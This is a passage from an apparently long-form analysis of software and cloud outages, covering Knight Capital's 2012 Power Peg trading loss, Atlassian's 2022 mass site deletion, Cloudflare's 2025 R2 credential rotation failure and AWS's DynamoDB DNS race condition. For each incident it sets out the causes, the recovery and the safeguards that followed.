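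A minimum-capacity check also would not prevent an outage caused by adding servers, because adding them takes no capacity away from any subsystem. The Kinesis outage of 2020 began after AWS added a relatively small number of servers to the front-end fleet. Each front-end server kept a thread, a separate strand of work within the operating system, for every other server in the fleet, so the addition pushed the number of threads on every server past a limit in the operating system's settings. The servers could then no longer route requests. AWS had to restart a fleet of many thousands at a few hundred an hour, and Kinesis did not return to normal until 22:23, more than 17 hours after the first alarms.

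AWS's outage of 24 December 2012 was much closer to GitLab's error than to the S3 outage, because it began with deleted data and involved no removal of servers. It affected load balancers, which spread incoming requests over a customer's servers. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) says that a developer inadvertently ran a maintenance process that deleted part of the production data recording how the load balancers were set up, and did not realise the mistake at the time. Existing load balancers kept working until AWS's software tried to change their settings without the missing records, so the team spent hours trying to work out why customers could manage new load balancers but not old ones. At the peak, 6.8% of running load balancers were affected, and Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Cloud Back Online After Major Christmas Outage* names Netflix among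 the customers hit. The first attempt to restore the data took several hours and failed, and AWS did not announce that the service was normal until 12:05 the next day, almost 24 hours after the deletion. The developer was one of very few people with access to the production data, but AWS had mistakenly made that access permanent when it should have required approval for each use. AWS restored the approval requirement, which makes it harder to change production data by accident. That requirement would probably have done little to prevent the S3 outage in 2017, when the employee had permission to remove servers and meant to remove some.

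## Knight Capital, August 2012: old code left on one of eight servers

Unlike the GitLab and S3 outages, which began when somebody ran a command, Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 began when the market opened and customers' orders arrived as planned. A technician had missed one server while installing new software a few days earlier. Later that morning, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

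Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes the failure in detail, but the SEC wrote it to show which rules Knight had broken. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw warns against using the order as a postmortem.

### A retired feature and a reused flag

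Knight's trading platform passed customers' orders, which it called parent orders, to an automatic router named SMARS. The router sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were on offer and where. SMARS ran on eight servers and handled at least 1% of US share trading.

Let *Q* be the number of shares in a parent order and *E* the number that its child orders have obtained so far. The program that sends the child orders should keep sending them until *E* reaches *Q*.

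SMARS contained the code for Power Peg, a way of handling orders that Knight stopped using in 2003. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second-hand account that draws partly on people who worked at Knight, explains that Power Peg kept an order open at a fixed price and renewed it each time somebody traded against it. Power Peg was designed to repeat in this way, and it relied on a running count of *E* to stop.

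Knight left the code on its servers after 2003, and an order with the Power Peg flag set to "yes" would still have run it. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted shares to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use the count. This disabled the count inside Power Peg, but nobody noticed because nobody retested it. The fault did no harm for seven years because no orders used the flag.

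In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned a pilot scheme for small investors' orders, the Retail Liquidity Program. The SEC approved it on 3 July for a start on 1 August, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so its customers could take part. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on the new code. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the message format had no spare flags.

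Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server that might receive an order with that flag. If Knight had used a new flag, a server that missed the update would probably have rejected the order or treated it as an ordinary one, because its old code had no instruction tied to that flag.

### The server that the deployment missed

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days, starting on 27 July. Staged installation usually limits the damage from bad software, since problems appear on the first few servers before the rest have changed. It did not protect Knight, because servers with the old and new code would have handled orders in the same way until the new programme opened.

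The technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and it had no written deployment procedures for SMARS, although other groups in the firm had them for their systems. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server.

Later accounts add an explanation that the SEC's order doesn't contain. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the technician ran a script that was supposed to update every server, but it skipped one that was down for maintenance and reported success. That account also gives SMARS ten servers instead of eight. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) repeats the story of the silently failing script as established fact. The story may be true, since the SEC says only that the technician did not copy the code and gives no reason.

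Which precaution would have worked depends on why the server was missed. If the technician forgot it, a colleague with a list of all eight servers could have caught the mistake. If a script wrongly reported success, a colleague who checked its output would have been misled too, and only checking the version on each server would have revealed the problem.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares through the new programme and SMARS buys them 100 at a time, which is close to the average size of Knight's trades that morning. The order carries the flag "yes", which starts the new code on an updated server. On the eighth server, the same flag starts Power Peg, which still sends child orders but no longer receives the count, so it behaves as if *E* were always zero.

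| Child orders executed | Shares bought by an updated server | *E* in its code | Shares bought by the eighth server | *E* in Power Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000, so it stops | 1,000 | 0 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

For the first ten child orders, the two servers buy the same number of shares. The updated server then stops, but the eighth keeps buying because its test, 0 < 1,000, stays true however many shares it buys. Knight's trades that morning averaged about seven a second for each parent order. At that rate, the eighth server would buy a million shares in about 24 minutes.

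Another part of Knight's order-handling system detected that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send that information to SMARS.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. These trades covered more than 397 million shares, nearly 1.9 million per customer order. (The SEC (2013) press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the formal order uses it for executions.) Before the SEC released its findings, Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* cited two anonymous sources who said the old system had multiplied trades by a thousand. The SEC's explanation involves no fixed multiple, because Power Peg kept trading until somebody stopped it.

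Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy. Trading on this scale also moved prices against Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 (Associated Press, 2012).

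Most of the trades stood. IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reported that 148 stocks were affected and that the NYSE cancelled trades in six of them. Knight could not undo the remaining trades on its own, as a company that deletes its own data might by restoring another copy, because the firms it had traded with had no obligation to reverse them. It had to get rid of the positions at whatever price it could find, and Goldman Sachs agreed to take the shares at a discount.

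On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million. Knight Capital Americas' *Annual Audited Report* later put it at $457.6 million, and the SEC put it at more than $460 million. On 6 August, investors bought shares for $400 million that gave them most of the company. In its notice of the deal, Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that customers and trading partners had lost confidence, and that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to operate. Knight merged with the trading firm GETCO in 2013.

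The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the loss. The case was the SEC's first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks of that access.

### The repair that spread the fault

While SMARS was still trading, staff searched for the cause. The new software that had gone live that morning was an obvious possible cause. In one attempt to solve the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where the technician had installed it correctly. This restored the old code, including Power Peg, on those servers, and further customer orders activated Power Peg there too.

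Engineers often do a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a program. They usually reason that because the old version worked yesterday, it will work today. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that rollback was the remedy in 15.2% of the incidents studied. Allspaw thought it unsurprising that Knight's staff would try one.

Knight's old version had indeed worked the day before, but on orders that did not carry the flag.

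| | No orders carry the flag (before 1 August) | Orders carry the flag (from 1 August) |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Normal trading | Normal trading |
| Old code | Normal trading | Power Peg trades without stopping |

The rollback changed only the software on the seven servers. Flagged orders kept coming, so those servers moved from the top right of this table to the bottom right, where the eighth already was. The staff presumably expected the rollback to return them to the bottom left, where SMARS had been for years.

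A rollback is therefore safe only if the old software was safe before and can safely handle the inputs it will now receive. Knight's old software was less safe than it looked even before August, because it had contained the broken Power Peg code since 2005. The rollback was a purer hidden-state error than the deployment before it, because the staff removed the code they meant to remove from the servers they meant to change. On most mornings the same operation would have been harmless.

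Rollbacks can also fail in less dramatic ways. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes a responder who abandoned a rollback halfway. A cache, a store of recent results, still held bad data from the new version, which made the old version look faulty too. In a paper about their database service DynamoDB, Amazon's engineers warn that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the deployment, and that testing often omits rollbacks (quoted in Willison, 2022). They now roll new software back on purpose before every deployment and test the result.

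#### What might have told the staff otherwise

Either faulty new code or a server without the new code would have caused wild trading from the opening bell on the first day of the programme. Faulty code should have produced excess orders from the seven updated servers, while a missing update should have affected only the eighth. A count of child orders for each server would probably have shown which was the cause within minutes. The SEC does not say whether Knight's staff had such a count or thought to look for one. According to Bloomberg News' sources, they went through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

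The order in which engineers undo a change can matter as much as the decision to undo it. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends changing the messages between servers in two phases. Engineers first update every server to read the new kind of message, while all of them still send the old kind. In the second phase, usually a few days later, the servers start sending the new kind. To undo the change, engineers stop all the servers from sending the new kind before removing the ability to read it.

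Knight's plan nearly followed this method. Knight began putting the new code on its servers on 27 July, and the flagged orders began on 1 August. But the method depends on checking that every server has completed the first phase before the second begins, and Knight didn't check. It then rolled back in the wrong order, removing the code that could read the flag while flagged orders were still arriving. Holding back those orders first would have stopped new ones from setting off Power Peg on any server, though it might not have halted the parent orders already running on the eighth.

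The AWS article also describes a test that might have exposed the fault in July. Engineers install a new version on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then roll it back, with realistic traffic throughout. If the traffic had included flagged orders, Power Peg would have started at the halfway stage. Knight may have tested less. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, staff tried the new kind of order on one live server before the launch, and that server had the update.

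#### Stopping instead of repairing

Knight could have stopped the trading by disconnecting SMARS from the market, without first diagnosing the fault. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reported that the NYSE contacted Knight within minutes of the opening, but Knight took more than half an hour to stop the trading. Traders at other firms were astonished, because their own systems had a switch to shut off trading. Trading volume on the exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it in the third, and peaked at 9:58. Stopping in the first few minutes would have prevented most of the trades.

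The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and relied on solving problems while the system stayed live. At 9:35 nobody knew the eventual loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute and makes that practice look indefensible in hindsight. Allspaw (2019) points out that when the NYSE found a fault in its own systems in July 2015 and deliberately halted trading for several hours, a newspaper opinion piece dismissed the halt as an overreaction to an ordinary glitch. Staff who expect that kind of criticism have a reason to keep looking for a repair. A written rule about when to stop would help them partly because the decision would be made in advance, under less pressure.

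### The emails and the risk monitor

Knight's computers produced evidence of the missed server before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, SMARS processed some customers' orders for pre-market trading, which were separate from the 212 that later ran out of control. As it did so, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff before the opening, naming SMARS and giving the error "Power Peg disabled".

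Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Unlike GitLab's backup warnings, the emails were delivered, but nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the cause.

The wording would not have helped a hurried reader much, because "Power Peg disabled" sounds like good news about a feature that Knight had dropped nine years before. Only someone who knew that Power Peg should no longer have been on any server would have been alarmed, and for that person one email was enough. The SEC does not discuss whether the same system had sent harmless messages of this kind on other days. If it had, ignoring them was a reasonable habit; otherwise, 97 in one morning should have stood out. The SEC is correct that the emails gave Knight a chance to prevent the losses, but that chance is much easier to see afterwards.

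The extra shares matched no unfilled parent order, so Knight's systems put them in a holding account called the 33 Account. When trading opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up there and could see that something was wrong. But they could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected them from several sources.

They were watching through PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. PMON showed positions only after the trades had happened. It didn't display limits, so a viewer had to remember that the limit for the 33 Account was $2 million. It had no automatic alarms, and on busy mornings it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, but Knight had not connected the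 limit to SMARS, so exceeding it had no effect on that system.

Knight did have automatic controls in other places. Several checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 customer orders were valid and passed these checks. Another limited the price of an order, but it did not apply to orders that, like the 212, had arrived before the market opened for the exchange's opening auction. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss, so the firm knew how to build such a control but had not put one on the router.

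The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that entered it. For each parent order, a simple version would add the shares already traded to the shares in child orders still waiting, and refuse any new child order that would take the total above *Q*. In the invented example, it would block the eleventh child order. Like AWS's minimum-capacity check, it would work whatever the cause, whether a forgotten server, a faulty script or a rollback. It would have to keep its own count, because a control that took *E* from Power Peg would also have read zero.

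### Test data left in use, October 2011

In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a different system traded on the wrong data. The firm had spent a weekend testing its disaster recovery with made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to produce automatic quotes, the prices at which it offers to buy and sell. The quoting system may have been working as intended, but it was using test data in real trading. Separate staging and production systems are supposed to prevent this kind of mix-up.

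Knight restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, because Knight fixed that system without considering how to stop wrong orders from any other system. Knight also still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on out-of-date data.

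The narrow response is understandable, because the loss was small compared with what followed, the cause was plain, and the changes dealt with it. But none of them affected SMARS. The broader fix would have been an automatic firm-wide limit, which did not need to be tight. A limit of $100 million on unexplained positions might have been too high to catch the October error, but at the average pace of 1 August 2012, SMARS would have reached it in about 40 seconds.

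## Atlassian, April 2022: deleting customers' whole sites instead of one app

In April 2022, Atlassian, an Australian company that sells software for tracking work and sharing documents, ran a script to remove an old app from customers' sites. It took more care than Knight, which had no written procedure for its deployment and nobody to check it. Atlassian's engineers reviewed the script, tested it on staging and tried it on 30 customers' sites without finding a problem. On the next run, the script deleted 883 whole sites instead of just the app. The deletions took 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

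### Apps and sites

In Atlassian's cloud service, a site holds everything a customer has licensed. It has its own web address and contains products such as Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents, along with their data, users and permissions. An app adds a feature to a product, so deleting an app removes only that feature, while deleting a site removes every product on it.

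The app, Insight – Asset Management, kept records of assets such as a company's equipment. In 2021 Atlassian built the same functions into one of its Jira products, which made the separate app redundant. According to its post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), the company planned to use an existing script to delete the old app from every site that still had it. The team that requested the deletion gave the team that ran it the identifiers of the sites where the apps were installed, instead of the identifiers of the apps.

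The confusion is understandable because a list of sites is a sensible way to show where an app needs deleting, and it becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it as a list of what to delete. This was a wrong-scope error, since each item deleted was larger than intended. The number of items was presumably right, with one site for each app, so checking the number of deletions would not have revealed the error.

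### An interface that accepted both kinds of identifier

The script sent each identifier to an API, an interface through which one program makes requests to another. This API accepted both site and app identifiers and deleted whatever the identifier referred to. In outline, it worked like this:

```
delete(id):
    object = look_up(id)
    remove(object)              # an app or a whole site
```

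The request didn't state which kind of object the engineers meant, so the API had nothing to compare the identifier with. One extra input would have fixed that:

```
delete(id, expected):
    object = look_up(id)
    if object.type != expected:
        refuse the request
    remove(object)

delete(id, expected = "app")    # what the script would call
```

The API would have rejected every site identifier on the list. A script that checks the whole list before deleting anything is safer still, because if only a few entries were wrong, it would otherwise keep deleting until it reached the first of them.

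Another solution is to have two operations, each of which accepts only its own type of identifier:

```
delete_app(id: AppId)
delete_site(id: SiteId)
```

This works only if something verifies the type. Identifiers in a list are plain text, so a script that labels every line an AppId without looking it up would mislabel any site identifiers. The script has to get the type from a lookup or from the identifier itself, such as from an "app-" or "site-" prefix. A prefix would also let a person reading the list see the mistake.

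### Why the safeguards missed the wrong list

Atlassian's safeguards covered the script, which worked as designed, but the mistake was in the list. A customer made much the same point in a forum thread that Atlassian (2022) opened during the outage, and objected to the company's description of the script as faulty.

The reviewers checked which endpoint (the API address that receives a request) the script called and how it called it. Both were correct, but nobody checked the identifiers against the apps they were supposed to refer to.

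The staging test could not have revealed the error, because the identifiers on the list did not exist in staging. Copying every customer's identifiers there would be a lot of work. A dry run in production is easier. The script looks up each identifier and prints what it would delete, without deleting anything. In this case, it would have listed 883 sites.

The first production run removed the app from 30 sites with no side effects. The engineers had obtained the correct identifiers for those sites before the miscommunication, so the run was good evidence that the script worked but didn't test the second list. It probably still made them more confident about running the script on that list. A pilot on the first few entries of the second list would have exposed the problem after deleting only a few sites. Atlassian could even have run the script on its own sites first and then paused, since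 its early count of about 700 affected sites excluded its own, which means roughly 180 of the 883 belonged to the company.

Monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow, and each deletion looked like an ordinary site closure by a customer. The script deleted about 38 sites a minute, so an alarm on the rate of site deletions might have worked if sites are normally deleted much more slowly.

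### The first ticket and the missing contacts

The script started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and went through the list in order. The first customer reported a problem at 07:46. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and deleted nearly 600 more before it finished at 08:01. Somebody would have had to connect a single support ticket with a maintenance job within minutes to save those remaining sites. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17 and confirmed at 08:53 that the script was the cause.

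Most of the 775 affected customers couldn't report the problem through Atlassian's support form, because it required a valid site address and theirs no longer worked. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, and many of the billing and technical contacts that Atlassian still had were out of date. AWS had a similar problem in 2017, when its outage prevented it from updating its status dashboard. Atlassian posted on its status page at 09:03 on the first day but made no broad public announcement until 7 April, which it later acknowledged was much too late.

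### Why restoring the sites took two weeks

Atlassian had backups and tested them. It could restore any single database to any moment in the past 30 days, restore a single customer's site, or in a disaster restore all customers into a new environment. It had no automated way to restore several hundred sites into an environment that other customers were still using.

Each of Atlassian's databases holds the data of many customers. Restoring a whole database to the morning of 5 April would have brought back the deleted sites, but it would also have erased everything the other customers on it had done since. Staff therefore had to extract each affected customer's data from the backups and put it into the live databases. A site's data is also spread over many services, whose records of users, permissions, attachments and apps have to match.

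Identifiers also slowed the recovery. Atlassian's first method created a new site, with new identifiers, for each deleted one. Many systems had stored the old identifiers in their own records on the assumption that they would never change, so staff had to update large amounts of data and coordinate with the makers of third-party apps. On 9 April, facing three weeks of work, the engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps.

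| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | New | Old ones reused |
| Steps | About 70, mostly one after another | Just over 30, many at the same time |
| Time once running well | About 48 hours for a batch of sites | About 12 hours for a site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |

Those times don't include all the waiting. In mid-April, iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reported that Atlassian was restoring customers in batches of 60 and each customer's restoration took four to five days from start to finish. Staff had to check each site and then ask the customer to check it, and more than 450 support engineers worked on this. According to Atlassian's forum updates, 49% of affected users had their sites back on 13 April, eight days after the deletion, and 99% had them three days later.

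Like AWS before the S3 outage, the company had practised recovery only on a smaller scale. It missed its own target for recovery time.

Atlassian reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. For most customers, staff chose a restore point five minutes before the deletion so that all the main databases would match. But for 57 customers whose sites were restored early, staff had fetched some database snapshots by hand and restored Confluence or Insight data from an earlier point. An audit found the gap, and Atlassian recovered the missing data. It was still helping those customers put the data back when it published its review, so the five-minute figure partly depended on unfinished work.

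### Whether permanent deletion was a second error

On 12 April, during the recovery, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, published an explanation that disclosed another error. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes his description of the script's two modes. One, for everyday use, marked data for deletion but kept it recoverable. The other permanently deleted data when compliance rules required it. Viswanath wrote that staff had run the script with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs".

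The full review lists two problems, the wrong identifiers and the API's lack of a warning, but doesn't mention the deletion mode. It also says the teams needed to "delete" the old app, where Viswanath had written "deactivate". If they meant to deactivate it, choosing permanent deletion was a separate mistake. If they meant to delete it permanently, the mode was right for the app and disastrous only because the list was wrong. The second reading would explain why the review omits the mode, but it contradicts Viswanath's plain statement that the mode was wrong.

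If the 30-site run also used the wrong mode, it would not have exposed that error either. Nobody wanted the retired app back, so nobody would have noticed that it was unrecoverable.

Marking the sites for deletion in the recoverable mode might have preserved only part of their data. The first fix Atlassian promised was to add soft delete to its provisioning workflows and all the relevant data stores, which suggests that some of them lacked it.

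### Soft delete as a repair

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions. It also promised to prevent anyone from deleting customer data in production without a soft delete first, and to erase the data permanently only after a set period. Staff would have to test restoring the data before any such operation, and would try each new operation on Atlassian's own sites before rolling it out to customers in stages.

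Stages alone would not have been enough in April, since the script had already run in two stages with two different lists. Atlassian also promised to verify that deletions can happen only after deactivation, and that safeguard probably would have been enough. Customers were using many of the 883 sites that morning, and a rule against deleting active sites would have protected those even if the engineers had correctly labelled every identifier as a site. AWS's minimum-capacity check works on the same principle.

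In its first progress update later in 2022, Atlassian reported that it had reviewed its major delete operations, designed soft and delayed deletion for sites and products, and begun implementing both. It had also restricted site deletion to the services that needed it, such as customer support systems. It planned to simulate a deletion on the scale of April's in the last quarter of the year.

The second update, near the end of 2022, describes an upcoming feature, Site Delayed Deletion. It would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, notify its administrators, and let them ask for the site back. By then, Atlassian had held a discussion-based recovery exercise, but the simulated deletion, on artificial sites, was delayed until the following quarter.

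Users can't open a suspended site, so a repeat of April's mistake would still cut them off at first, but staff could lift the suspension instead of rebuilding each site from backups. Fourteen days is ample time for customers like the one who complained after eight minutes to report the problem. It may be too short for owners who seldom log in, and many of the sites deleted in April were inactive or belonged to small accounts. Compliance rules sometimes require permanent deletion, so soft delete can't replace it entirely, and permanent deletion needs the strictest checks.

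### Other cleanups that hit the wrong thing

A year later, a cleanup job at Microsoft also deleted a container instead of an item inside it. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for teams that build software, was down in southern Brazil for more than ten hours on 24 May 2023. In Microsoft's postmortem, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, the engineering manager Eric Mattingly explains that engineers had replaced an outdated code library, which required many mechanical edits. One of them, in a job that deletes old database snapshots, replaced the call that deletes a database with the call that deletes the server hosting it. The job deleted the server along with 17 production databases. Microsoft already had separate operations for the two kinds of object, the remedy suggested above for Atlassian, but the code called the wrong one. Microsoft had run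 the new version internally without trouble, apparently because no snapshot there was old enough for the job to delete. No data was lost, but TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure outage was caused by a simple typo* notes that engineers took almost four hours to identify the cause and then had problems with the backups and the web servers. WinBuzzer's *Major Microsoft Azure Outage in Brazil Caused by Typo* (2023) lists the repairs: a test that deletes real snapshots, locks that prevent the accidental deletion of important resources, and separate servers for snapshots, which would limit the damage from the same wrong call to snapshots.

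Checking the type of each object doesn't help when a list contains the wrong items of the right type. On 14 February 2024, Atlassian set out to delete domain names that its services no longer used to reach one another, but also deleted active ones. Atlassian (2024) reports that this disrupted customers in every region, and that the company was slow to detect the problem because its monitoring covered individual services instead of the system as a whole. But the outage lasted just under three hours, because engineers could restore the names by rolling back the deployment.

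On 2 February 2026, a recurring Microsoft job that turns off anonymous access to storage accounts mistakenly turned it off for some accounts that needed it. Those accounts held software that new virtual machines download when they start, so customers in many regions could not create or expand their machines. The preliminary review in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) attributes the error to a data synchronisation problem in the logic that selected the accounts. Microsoft had introduced the job one region at a time, but this problem made it change accounts in all those regions within a short time.

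## Two outages of 2025: credentials sent to the wrong environment, and a cleanup that relied on an old check

Atlassian's script deleted whole sites because its engineers gave it the wrong list. In March 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, cut off their own storage service by deleting an old set of access keys. They meant to delete those keys, but they wrongly believed that production had already switched to the new ones. Seven months later, a program at AWS automatically deleted a set of network addresses that another program had just put into use.

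### Replacing the keys at Cloudflare

R2 is Cloudflare's service for storing files, similar to Amazon's S3. Customers' requests go to a program called the R2 Gateway, which saves files to a separate storage system and fetches them from it. The Gateway identifies itself to the storage system with credentials (an ID and a secret key). Cloudflare replaces these regularly so stolen ones don't work for long.

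This replacement is called rotation. For a while both the old and new credentials are valid, so the Gateway never has to stop. The procedure had five steps, according to Jones, in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*:

1. Create new credentials in the storage system and leave the old ones valid.
2. Give the production Gateway the new secret key.
3. Give it the new ID and deploy it, so that it starts using the new credentials.
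4. Remove the old credentials from the storage system.
5. Watch the dashboards and logs to confirm that the change worked.

Step 4 is safe only if steps 2 and 3 worked on the production Gateway, but the procedure didn't call for confirmation until step 5.

The engineers used Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, for steps 2 and 3. The Gateway has separate copies for production and development, and both commands needed the option `--env production` to reach the production copy. The engineers left the option out of both commands, so Wrangler silently used a default environment, which in this case was not production.

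| Time (UTC) | What the engineers did | Production Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 19:49 | Created new credentials | Using the old ones, which work |
| 20:19 | Installed the new ones in the wrong environment | Still using the old ones, which work |
| 20:37 | Removed the old ones | Still using the old ones, which will soon fail |
| 22:30 | Installed another new set in the wrong environment | Still using the old ones, which are failing |
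| 22:45 | Installed new credentials in production | Using the new ones, and R2 recovers |

From 21:38 to 22:45, every write to R2 failed, along with about 35% of reads. Most reads still worked because a cache in front of the storage system could supply many files. Cloudflare's image and video services rely on R2, so uploads to them failed too. Cloudflare lost no stored data.

The installation at 20:19 was a wrong-target error. The removal at 20:37 was a hidden-state error, because the engineers removed the right credentials from the right system at the right point in the procedure. Rereading the removal command would not have revealed the mistake, which was in two commands that they had run 18 minutes earlier and that had apparently succeeded.

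### Why R2 looked healthy for an hour

The overlap between the old and new credentials protects customers from an interruption, but it also hid the failed installation. While both sets were valid, production worked with either, so a dashboard of successful requests looked the same whether or not steps 2 and 3 had worked.

The dashboards stayed normal after the removal because the deletion took about an hour to spread through the storage system. Anyone who followed step 5 and watched for half an hour would have concluded that the rotation had gone well.

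The failures increased gradually. The engineers suspected that the storage system had not fully received the new credentials, so they created another set at 22:15, which made no difference. At 22:30 they installed new credentials on the Gateway to test whether the earlier ones were faulty, again without specifying the environment. They could learn nothing about production from that test, but its failure could easily have led them to conclude that the credentials weren't the problem. Six minutes later they found the error in the production Gateway's release history. Finding the cause took 58 minutes of the outage, and fixing it took nine.

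Cloudflare now records the last few characters of the credential ID that the Gateway uses. Before removing old credentials, engineers must confirm that the storage system's logs show the new ID. This check tests the belief that step 4 depends on, which the dashboards did not test. Engineers should probably look for the old ID too, because requests from a development Gateway could put the new ID in the logs while production still uses the old one.

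Cloudflare also moved credential rotation to a release tool that requires the right environment, and wrote down its informal rule that two people should check the process. The two-person check is the weaker safeguard, because a colleague who sees two successful commands and a healthy dashboard has little reason to object.

Later that year, Cloudflare made Wrangler warn users who don't name an environment when their project has several. The warning covers ten risky commands, including both commands from the March outage, but doesn't stop them from running. In November, Cloudflare (2025) described a setting that lets developers choose the environment once for both building and deploying a program, with a check that the two match. This should prevent some mix-ups, but a setting made earlier in a terminal is one more piece of system state that a developer can forget.

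### The R2 outage of February 2025

On 6 February, six weeks before the failed rotation, R2 was completely down for 59 minutes. An employee responding to a report of a phishing site hosted on R2 had disabled the whole production Gateway instead of just the site's address or storage area. According to Cloudflare, its abuse-handling system did not block employees from disabling services in the company's own accounts.

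The R2 team found the cause 28 minutes after the outage began, but the internal tool for turning the Gateway back on depended on R2, so they had to ask another team with lower-level access to do it. Cloudflare then prevented products in its internal accounts from being disabled and began requiring a second person's approval for unusual abuse responses. It also said it wanted built-in controls, rather than training or process, to prevent operator errors, but the March rotation still relied on engineers remembering to type an option.

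### How AWS keeps DynamoDB's addresses current

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up a name, such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com, in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. In each region the name points to hundreds of load balancers, and AWS often has to change this list as it adds machines or moves traffic away from faulty ones.

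AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that do this work. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactors apply the plans in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work independently in different groups of data centres, so updates continue if one fails.

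AWS engineer Craig Howard gave more detail in a talk, available as a machine transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To apply a plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of DNS records, then changes a pointer so that DynamoDB's name leads to it. The old set stays in place for a while so that AWS can undo the change by moving the pointer back. After applying a plan, the Enactor deletes sets much older than the new one to keep them from piling up.

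DynamoDB has several names, called endpoints, for different kinds of connection, and an Enactor updates them one at a time. Before updating an endpoint, the Enactor must take its lock, a record that lets only one Enactor make changes at a time. The Enactor waits and tries again if another Enactor has the lock. Before starting a plan, the Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check only once, however long the updates then take.

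### How the addresses disappeared

The timeline below uses the plan numbers from Howard's illustration, which are not the real ones. Enactor A is the delayed one.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied, which it is.
2. A finds the lock taken several times in a row. It waits after each attempt and falls far behind.
3. The Planner keeps producing plans, and the other Enactors keep applying them.
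4. Enactor B finishes applying plan 145 to all the endpoints and starts deleting old plans.
5. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint and applies plan 110, replacing plan 145. It doesn't repeat its check.
6. B's cleanup deletes plan 110 because it is far older than plan 145. The main endpoint now has no addresses.
7. The Enactors try to apply newer plans, but every update fails.

Step 6 happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name in the US-EAST-1 region got a reply with no error message and no address, so they couldn't connect.

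The failed updates in step 7 made the outage much longer. Each update also saved the current plan for use in a rollback, and the Enactors' code could not handle a missing current plan. Howard said the next plan would otherwise have restored the addresses very quickly.

Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and the engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that directly identified the cause. The plans had long random identifiers, which tired people struggled to tell apart. Many of the repair tools were also designed on the assumption that the Enactors were working. Connections returned between 2:25 and 2:40, as other computers discarded their stored copies of the empty reply.

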